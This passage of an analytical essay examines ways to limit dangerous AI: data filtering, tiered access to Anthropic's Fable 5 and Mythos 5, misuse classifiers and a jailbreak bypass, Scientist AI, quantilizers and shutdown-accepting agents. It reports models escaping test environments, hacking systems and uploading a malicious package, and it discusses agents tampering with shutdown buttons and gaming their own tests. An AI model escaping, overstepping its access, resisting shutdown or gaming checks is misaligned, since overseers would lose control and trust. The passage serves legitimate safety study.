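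O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information by searching, the user could have found it too, so the model adds little. This seems right for simple facts. But their questions were supposed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the experiment shows only that a filtered model can answer simple questions about a text it is given. It doesn't show whether such a model could explain a paper its user can't follow, or combine twenty such papers, which is the kind of help a novice would want.

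A capable model might also work out what it was never taught. Suppose a developer deletes every mention of 17 × 23 = 391 from the training data. The model will still get the answer if it can multiply, so the developer would have to remove its ability to multiply to prevent that. But arithmetic won't reveal the melting point of a newly made compound, because somebody has to measure it.

Filtering works to some extent in biology because much of the subject consists of facts that a model has to read to know, such as a melting point. But a model can work out some of biology from other things it has learned, as it can with multiplication. General models have predicted unpublished measurements of a virus's shell without explicit training for the task, and a developer can't filter out results that nobody has published. Models can also learn from small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi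 and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent system could reconstruct missing facts remains largely untested. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weak even for their size and had not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Larger models lose more from filtering, but they are also better at reasoning and searching, and nobody has published a test of which effect is stronger in a frontier model.

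### Why hacking is harder to remove

To find the OpenBSD flaw, a model has to understand how computers number the data they send and how arithmetic can overflow. Ordinary programmers need the same knowledge, so removing it would make the model bad at writing network software. Deleting every article about hacking from its training data would not remove this knowledge.

A filter could still remove descriptions of known attack techniques, which might slow a model's attempts to turn a software flaw into a working exploit. But a model with access to a computer can test an attack, see whether the program crashes, and try again. Checking a guess about a pathogen takes a laboratory and perhaps weeks of work, so a model can rediscover missing knowledge about software much more easily than missing knowledge about pathogens.

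Removing knowledge about dangerous viruses also costs a developer less money than removing knowledge about software flaws. Most people who use a chatbot will never need to know how a virus becomes more transmissible, but anyone who uses one to write software wants it to notice a missing check.

The good results for cybersecurity don't contradict this. The WMDP questions test what a model can recall or recognise, and Roland and colleagues measured how well their model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers. A model could do badly on both tests and still be good at finding bugs.

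O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes left models easier to provoke. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but fails for behaviour that requires no special information. The Singapore Consensus says researchers don't yet understand which kinds of abilities filtering works for.

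### The cost to legitimate users

Removing hazardous biology from a model seems to have almost no effect on its usefulness to most people, but the effect grows quickly for people who work near the removed subject. Glarou and Jaggi tried to protect biology in their experiment, but the loss on biology questions still rose by between a seventh and a third as much as the loss on medical questions, depending on the method.

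Imprecise filters make this worse. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 98 hazardous documents it catches, it would also flag about 125 harmless ones, many of which are presumably ordinary biology.

Vaccine researchers would lose the most from filtering, since they need much of the same knowledge as someone making a weapon. None of these experiments measured how much worse a filtered model would be at vaccine research. When O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering had preserved knowledge of harmless biology, they used high-school and college biology and left out virology, because it overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove.

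Rathi and Radford's results suggest how poorly a model could serve someone whose whole field has been removed from it. Their token-filtered model answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Its output included the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The model would be useless to a doctor, and a patient might be worse off using it than using no model at all.

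Mistakes in choosing what to remove from the training data are also slow to fix. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's filter on users' requests was blocking too much harmless biology, and that changing the filter cut the interruptions by about 85%. A developer who had removed the knowledge would have to train the model again, unless the knowledge was in a module that could be switched back on.

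### How far the window widens

The invented office assistant has to reach a usefulness of 6 with a hazard below 5. If it has an office skill of 8, a biology skill of 8 and an autonomy of 3, its usefulness is 7 and its hazard is 8, so it is too dangerous. If filtering lowers biology to 3, usefulness falls to 6 and hazard to 3, and the assistant meets both requirements. For the vaccine laboratory, which values biology three times as much as each of the other abilities, the same change lowers usefulness from 7 to 4, and the model is no longer worth buying.

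Removing dangerous knowledge therefore helps most with general models that a company keeps on its own servers, when the danger is a novice who wants a biological weapon and most customers have no interest in virology. It helps less with open-weight models, because it only delays someone who has suitable text and a little money to train the knowledge back in. It does little against cyberattacks, because the skills they require are so close to the ones customers are paying for.

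Removing dangerous knowledge does almost nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of the model, which depends on planning and a broad understanding of the world. If the office assistant had an autonomy of 7, its hazard would be at least 7 no matter how little biology it knew.

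## Offering one model at two levels of access

If a developer removes virology knowledge from a model, vaccine researchers lose it along with everyone else. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can instead leave the knowledge in and control who uses it.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those filters lifted and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend software or run critical infrastructure. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, but by June it considered its safeguards strong enough for a general release.

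Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as two systems in the notation of the safe window. Both are supposed to stay below the hazard limit, Fable 5 because the filters stop dangerous requests and Mythos 5 because the people who can use it are unlikely to make them.

The company can also remove the filters for some subjects and keep the rest. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. That version would suit the hypothetical vaccine laboratory, where a model with little knowledge of biology would be useless.

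Anthropic kept the two levels in version 5.1, released in September, and version 5.2, released on 9 November. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos still differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity.

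OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI adopted further safety practices after finding that Astra, a model it had not yet released, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

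### What happens to a request

When someone sends Fable 5 a request, smaller, separate AI systems called classifiers check whether it involves cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Distillation is when a competitor collects a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. If no classifier flags the request, Fable 5 answers just as Mythos 5 would. If one does, the request goes to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a message about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

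At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but most requests about biology and chemistry fell back. Anthropic had previously blocked only a short list of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough.

The fallback makes mistakes less serious. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer from the weaker model, which is usually much better than a refusal. An attacker who asks about a blocked subject gets help only from a model that Anthropic already sells to everyone. This works only while the weaker model is safe, and the weaker models are improving too. By August the fallback was Opus 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If a later Opus model crosses the hazard limit, Anthropic will need a different fallback.

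The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and requests that could come from an attacker or a defender, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that only slightly resemble an attack, and Anthropic made this range much wider for Fable 5 than before.

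The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak might get a user into the margin but no further. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, gives access to a whole class of harmful behaviour.

In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks. It hopes to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch attackers first. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, since an attacker can spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests.

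Fable 5 originally had one more limit, which users couldn't see. If someone asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing a training pipeline, the system made the answer worse. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that this angered researchers and developers. Within days Anthropic apologised and made these requests fall back visibly, like the others.

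The apology, which Willison (2026) reprinted, gives a reason for the secrecy. People can probe a visible filter to find its boundary, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. The trade-off is real, but hiding the filter makes each false alarm more harmful. A researcher who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the question was too hard or the filter made a mistake, so they don't know to ask another model.

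### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Very few people who use a chatbot want to attack anyone, so even an accurate filter stops mostly harmless requests. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.) Out of 10 million requests, the results are:

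| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Stopped | 99 | 99,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,899,901 |

The filter stops about 1,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. In general, if p is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it stops, the ratio is

(1 − p)f / pc.

Because p is so small, f must also be very small. To stop just one harmless request for each malicious one, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 100,000 harmless requests. Cutting false alarms by 85% would still leave about 150 for each malicious request.

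A filter like this can still be worth using. If each false alarm costs a user a dollar's worth of time, stopping one malicious request costs about $1,000. If even one malicious request in a million would otherwise lead to a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the expected loss from each is $1 million, about 1,000 times the cost of stopping it.

But false alarms don't affect all users equally. Suppose biologists send 1% of the harmless requests, and the filter blocks 90% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate of false alarms is still only about 1%, even though the model is nearly unusable for the biologists.

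This is the best argument for trusted access. In the example, nine-tenths of the false alarms involve biologists, so exempting them would reduce the ratio from about 1,000 to about 100. The company would have to vet people well enough that attackers rarely got the exemption, but it would need to vet only a small fraction of its users.

Knowing who the biologists are also helps the company stop persistent attackers. Someone who rephrases a malicious request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one version past a filter that catches 99% of them, if the attempts are independent. If the company suspends accounts after five alarms, the chance falls to about 5%. But a harmless biologist would typically reach five alarms within six requests, so the company can be strict about repeated alarms only if it exempts the people who set them off innocently.

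### What blocked researchers lose

Some users complained from the start that harmless questions set off the filters and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Such interruptions are to be expected with agents, because they make many requests per task and each one can cause a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per request, a task of five requests has a 5% chance of at least one, and a task of 100 requests has a 63% chance.

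Programmers were annoyed too. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, said customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

Complaints don't show how much research the filters prevented, but Anthropic's comparisons of its own models give a rough idea of what a biologist loses when a request falls back to another model. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

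In a later exercise, which Mowshowitz quotes, teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult technical task with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing their results without the model would have taken 15 working days, and that reproducing work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the results were still some way from practical use.

Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. A change in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly helping people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology the classifier allows, but kept virology and toxicology blocked. With version 5.1, some users also saw about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

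Better rules can separate homework from weapons research, but they can't identify someone pretending to be a vaccine developer. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, so an impostor could send exactly the same request as a real developer. The company needs to know something about the person to tell them apart, so virologists will probably continue to depend on trusted access however good the classifiers become.

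### The withdrawal in June

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same problems. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had only got into the safety margin.

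If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift. But that conclusion came from the company whose product was at stake, and it took time to reach. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that Fable 5 might be too dangerous to release publicly if people could easily get around its safeguards, because Anthropic itself had decided that the model without safeguards was.

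Someone who gets past every filter on Fable 5 immediately has the abilities of Mythos 5. Even a small flaw in a filter is alarming because nobody knows at first how much it exposes. Removing dangerous knowledge has an advantage here, because someone who persuades a model without virology to cooperate still has to teach it virology.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This makes the model less useful to programmers in order to block a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

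Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it lets an attacker do much more than existing tools allow, works for many kinds of attack, needs little effort to use and is easy to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. If the scale had existed in June, the government might have had a reason to wait for tests before acting, though someone would still have had to run them.

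### Better models need better filters

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

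A filter that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next even if it works exactly as well. If N people send one request each, the expected harm from misuse is roughly

N × p × (1 − c) × d,

where d is the average harm done by a malicious request that gets through. Suppose a new model makes d ten times as large. To keep the expected harm the same, the filter has to miss only 0.1% of malicious requests instead of 1%. The company can achieve that by widening the safety margin, which stops more harmless requests, or by building a better classifier, which takes time.

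Anthropic chose to wait. Its models were useful enough for the public, but it had no filter that would keep their hazard below its limit. The safe window for general release had closed, at least temporarily, and better classifiers could reopen it. The pause also shows that a company can enforce such a limit on itself even when it loses sales, though other companies might not.

### Who gets the stronger version

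Selective access gives a few companies the power to decide who can use the most capable systems, and they can favour large partners, friendly governments or themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google belong to Project Glasswing, while a small software company may have to defend itself with a weaker model. The June withdrawal shows that a government can also decide who gets access, and may do so by nationality.

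The limit on AI development is the most suspicious, because a company that stops customers from using its model to build competing models protects its business, whatever its motives. *Behold Mythos!* compares this to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to make software that competes with Microsoft's, and objects to the restriction even when users know about it.

The same article describes the division between Fable and Mythos as reasonable while security teams prepare. Giving everyone the same hacking ability would favor attackers, who can use it immediately, while defenders need time to install fixes. The restriction is also narrow, since most people get the full model for nearly everything they do. Anthropic accepts that a company shouldn't set the terms alone, and wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

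This is a good reply for hacking and virology, where the danger is clear and outsiders can apply for access. It is weaker for AI development, because nobody outside the company can easily tell a safety measure from a commercial one. It also depends on the head start ending. If companies restrict every new model, the selected users will always be a generation ahead, even though each restriction is temporary. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help with unfair decisions, but they wouldn't remove that lead.

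### Where controlling users doesn't help

A filter on Anthropic's servers has no effect on a model that people run on their own computers. Open-weight models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill. If that gap holds for hacking, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would appear between July 2026 and April 2027.

Access limits therefore provide a delay of months, and its value depends on how people use the time. Software maintainers can use a restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have one as good. Fewer such repairs are possible in biology, though governments could use the time to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The delay would last longer if the makers of open-weight models removed dangerous knowledge before releasing them.

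Theft could end the delay immediately. The classifiers are separate programs, so a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei gave protecting the parameters as one of the main reasons for postponing the training of Anthropic's next model. Criminals can also buy access from someone who has it, and a resold Mythos account would lack the filters that a resold Fable account still has.

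Developers also use their own models, often before anyone else can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through customers' use. Developers can limit their employees' access too. According to Johnson, Anthropic held back one frontier model from full internal use while it strengthened its monitoring.

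In loss of control, the danger comes from the model rather than the user. During the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Better customer vetting wouldn't have prevented the escapes, because the developers were running the models themselves.

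Trusted access might even increase the risk that a model acts against its users' intentions. Anthropic rates this tendency as very low in Mythos 5, but worries about settings where the model has extensive access to sensitive assets. The vetted users, who get the version with fewer filters, include organisations that run critical infrastructure. A classifier that checks the model's output might stop it from hacking on its own initiative, but Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity classifiers for these users.

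In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. The risk of misuse depends on a system's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the system, how well anyone can see its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

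## Designs that withhold goals or limit effort

Vetting customers does not stop a model from acting against everyone's wishes. Some researchers want to design systems without that danger that still keep most of their broad knowledge. They propose giving a system no goals, limiting how hard it pursues the goals it has, capping its abilities at human level, or making it accept being switched off.

### Scientist AI

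Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that losing control of a system takes all three, so a developer can limit the last two without reducing intelligence. Their Scientist AI would have no goals and could only output probabilities.

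The system has two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, each describing causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short, and each extra bit of length halves its starting weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. For data D, a question X and a possible answer Y,

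P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T),

where the sum runs over all the theories T. In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network estimates the result.

The averaging matters most when the Scientist AI serves as a guardrail, which checks an agent's proposed actions and vetoes the risky ones. For example, an agent might propose releasing a microbe that eats spilled oil. Two theories fit the evidence equally well, but the chance of serious harm is 0.1% under one and 20% under the other. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, so a normal model might report 0.1%. The Scientist AI would average the two and report about 10%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the release.

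A chatbot learns to write what people would write, including flattery and lies. The Scientist AI would instead store a sentence X from its training data as "someone wrote X" and treat the truth of X and the writer's motives as possible causes of the writing. Its users could then ask whether X is true, not just whether people say it is.

The Scientist AI can't run a project by itself, but it can suggest experiments that would help decide between theories, and people would carry them out. Relying on people adds little delay in a laboratory where each experiment takes a month, but a predictor that only answers questions can't defend a computer network, which takes thousands of quick actions. The Scientist AI could still be useful there as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions, because software can check each one much faster than a person can approve it. But Bengio and colleagues say the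 guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, so adding one can't be cheap.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, add the result to the next query, and repeat. Karnofsky's tool AI has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop, and also warn that someone could use the Scientist AI to design biological weapons without building an agent. They propose using a second copy of it to screen questions and answers, but say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

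Like the filters on Fable 5, this screening works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, so the design adds little protection against misuse beyond what ordinary filters provide.

The predictor might also become an agent without anyone making it one. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money, which makes the forecast come true. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true, the system could learn to make forecasts that influence events. The Scientist AI's training therefore uses a fixed set of data and never depends on what happened after the system gave an answer. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the system to pursue a plan.

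Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this reasoning into a bound. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would carry too much risk of a specified harm even with its guardrail on. They group possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the network's parameters are still random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

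probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many wrong answers that all support the same plan. To use invented numbers, suppose a plan works only if the guardrail misses the danger on 12 separate questions, and a random predictor has a one-in-ten chance of missing it on each. If the errors are independent, R is one in a trillion. Even if training made dangerous predictors 1,000 times as common, the bound would be one in a billion. They expect C to be modest because training doesn't reward a predictor for the effects of its answers.

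Nobody has measured C or R for a real system. If a single hidden goal caused all 12 errors, they wouldn't be independent, and the chance of all 12 could be far higher than one in a trillion. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises and never rewards. This is plausible but needs testing on large networks. The bound also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and any agent that someone builds around the predictor. The step that converts ordinary text into labelled claims exists only as a list of requirements.

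Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero's summary of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is true at most of the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, because a more accurate predictor would still be more helpful to a poisoner.

LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so for now outsiders can judge only a design and a formal argument. The new money is less than 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year, which is a problem for a guardrail that has to keep up with frontier models. In the short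 term LawZero could adapt an existing model, as the 2025 paper suggests, but that model would have the human-like tendencies the design is supposed to avoid. LawZero is now working on agentic extensions of the predictor, so its own researchers don't expect prediction alone to be enough.

### Quantilizers

An agent that always picks the action with the highest score will exploit any mistake in the score. If its designers tell it to make money on the stock market but don't tell it to avoid crashes, it may cause a crash. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name, proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative. MIRI announced her paper in *New paper* (2015), and it was presented in 2016.

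A quantilizer starts from a distribution D of actions that people trust, such as the trades a careful human trader might make. Its designers also choose a fraction q. The quantilizer then does three things:

1. It ranks the actions by score.
2. It keeps the best ones, going down the list until they make up a fraction q of the probability in D.
3. It picks one of these at random, in the same proportions as in D.

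With q = 0.01, a program could approximate this by drawing 1,000 trades from D and picking one at random from the best 10.

The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the probability of the rest by 1/q. No action a can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. Let c(a) be the cost of an action, which is never negative and can include harms the designers forgot to put in the score. Then the expected cost is

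E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

The proof doesn't use the score at all, so the bound holds however badly the designers chose it.

The bound limits the chance of a disaster if disastrous actions have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0. If the careful trader causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit only if every disastrous trade scores in the top 1%.

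No rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A rule that made an action more than 1/q times as likely as in D would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. So every action has a maximum probability, and a quantilizer gets the highest expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum until the probabilities add up to 1.

The next table shows what a designer gains by lowering q. It assumes that the quality of plans in D follows a bell curve and that one plan in a million is disastrous.

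| q | Average quality, in standard deviations above the average for D | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | Certainty |

In the last row, the bound rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 100%. As q approaches zero, 1/q grows without limit and the quantilizer turns into the maximizer it was supposed to replace. But most of the improvement in quality comes while q is still relatively large. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.000001 not quite doubles the gain in quality and makes the bound 10,000 times worse.

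The same inequality limits success. If only one plan in a billion from D would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds a cure at most one time in 10 million. It can reliably do what its human models do on a good day, but not something they would almost never think of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, expects methods like this to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The loss could be small for routine work, where good plans are common, but very large for the research projects that people most want AI for.

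The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If each of 10,000 separate plans carries a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If an agent quantilizes each step of a plan instead of the plan as a whole, the factors multiply. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, the combined factor is about a million, which raises the guaranteed limit on the trader's one-in-a-million risk to about 100%.

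The safety of quantilizing depends on D being safe to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, which will very likely yield a good apple. It then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If one apple in a hundred were rotten, choosing from the best-looking 1% would not guarantee any chance of a good apple, since the rotten ones might look best.

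The obvious source is a model trained to predict what people do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from such a model as a natural way to build a quantilizer, but expresses doubt about how much safety this adds. One reason for doubt is that a model can imitate ordinary behaviour well and still be wrong about very rare behaviour. To be 95% confident that disasters occur less than once in a million samples, someone would have to examine about three million samples without finding a disaster. A partial reply is that the limit on risk rises only in proportion to the error. If disasters are ten times as common as the designers thought, the limit is ten times as high. Even so, one participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem.

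### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) survey the limits of human thought and recommend building some of them into an AGI for safety, by capping its computing power and memory or making it worse at certain tasks. Alan Turing described a similar handicap when he proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a human in conversation. His imaginary machine paused for about 30 seconds over an addition and got it wrong, since an instant, correct answer would have shown it was a machine.

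This approach aims to stop the system from exceeding human abilities by several orders of magnitude. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) summarises it as an AGI that would be no more capable than an average person but would still have general intelligence. Some human biases might also be worth copying if they steer the system away from harmful behaviour.

Limiting an AGI's speed removes some of the advantages that make it more dangerous than a competent adult. It also makes human supervision more practical. If an agent takes a minute per step, a person who needs another minute to approve each step only doubles the total time. But speed is one of the main reasons to use an agent, so the limit also makes it less useful.

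The rest of the loss in usefulness depends on which skills the developer caps and at what level. A system held to average skill in everything could do office work, but it couldn't predict protein structures or find a flaw that experts had missed for 27 years. Capping only the dangerous skills would sacrifice less, but the developer would have to separate them from the useful ones. A system capped at the level of the best humans would be more useful than one held to average skill, but also more dangerous, since a few human experts could already make a biological weapon.

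The main objection to limiting individual systems is that a company could run 10,000 copies of one that is no smarter than a person, and together they could do far more than a person can. A system could also get around a memory limit if it can write notes to a file. Developers could respond by limiting the total computing power and storage available to all the copies, both of which they can measure precisely. But better software does more with the same hardware, so a limit that holds a system to human level today may not do so next year. Bostrom's worry about stunting applies here too.

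### Agents that accept being shut down

An off switch protects people only if the system doesn't interfere with it. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why these demands conflict.

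The first two theorems concern agents that distinguish finely between outcomes, as useful agents must. Given some innocent-looking assumptions, such an agent will often prefer that the button be pressed or prefer that it not be, and will often act on the preference. A simplified case shows why. Consider three possible days for a cleaning robot:

- S: someone shuts it down at noon, after it has cleaned three rooms.
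- S+: someone shuts it down at noon, after it has cleaned four rooms.
- L: nobody shuts it down, and it cleans eight rooms by evening.

A useful robot prefers S+ to S. If it were indifferent between S and L, and also between S+ and L, it would have to be indifferent between S and S+, which it isn't. So in at least one of the comparisons with L, it must care whether it is shut down. Making it prefer shutdown would not solve the problem, because it might then misbehave to get someone to press the shutdown button.

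Thornley's third theorem is that more patient agents, meaning those that care more about the future, will give up more to influence the button. Suppose an agent values today's work at 1 and each later day's work at d times the day before. If someone presses the button tonight, the agent loses all its future work, which is worth d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d). If tampering would lower the chance of a press by ten percentage points, the agent should be willing to give up work worth up to a tenth of that amount.

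| d | Most it would pay to tamper, in days of work | Present value of a reward 30 days away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 97% |

An agent with d = 0.9 has little reason to tamper, but also little reason to work on anything that takes a month.

Some developers might accept the impatience. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes short-sighted training as more promising than quantilizers. In short-sighted training, outcomes beyond a time limit don't affect what the agent learns. For example, an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program could learn to write easy tests so that its program passes. It won't learn this if its training doesn't reward the test-writing for the program's later success. A human overseer can consider longer-term effects when approving the agent's actions, but the agent may then miss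 good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise.

Thornley prefers to drop the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. People often have neither attitude. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may still be torn if the lawyer's salary rises by $100. If they had been exactly indifferent, the raise would have made them prefer law. Thornley wants agents to be torn in this way between any two futures with different shutdown times, but to have ordinary preferences between futures with the same shutdown time. The cleaning robot can then prefer S+ to S and have no preference between either of them and L.

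Such an agent also needs a rule for uncertain outcomes. Thornley's rule forbids an option if another does at least as well for every possible time of shutdown and better for some. Here is a choice between leaving the button alone and paying 1 to block it:

| Option | Value if shut down early | Value if not | Chance of early shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | 50% | 6.5 |
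| Pay to block it | 2 | 9 | 1% | 8.9 |

An ordinary agent compares the expected values and blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares 3 with 2 and 10 with 9, and leaves the button alone. It ignores any change in the chance of shutdown, however large, so it won't give up any value to cause one.

This makes an agent somewhat less useful, because an agent with no preference about when it stops may be careless about accidents. A delivery robot, for example, would not avoid a crash just because it would end the run, so its designers would have to penalize the damage itself. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where the agents could delay their own shutdown. The agents received less reward for repeating a run length, and they learned to vary the length at random while still collecting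 coins efficiently. It is much harder to tell whether the method works on a frontier model.

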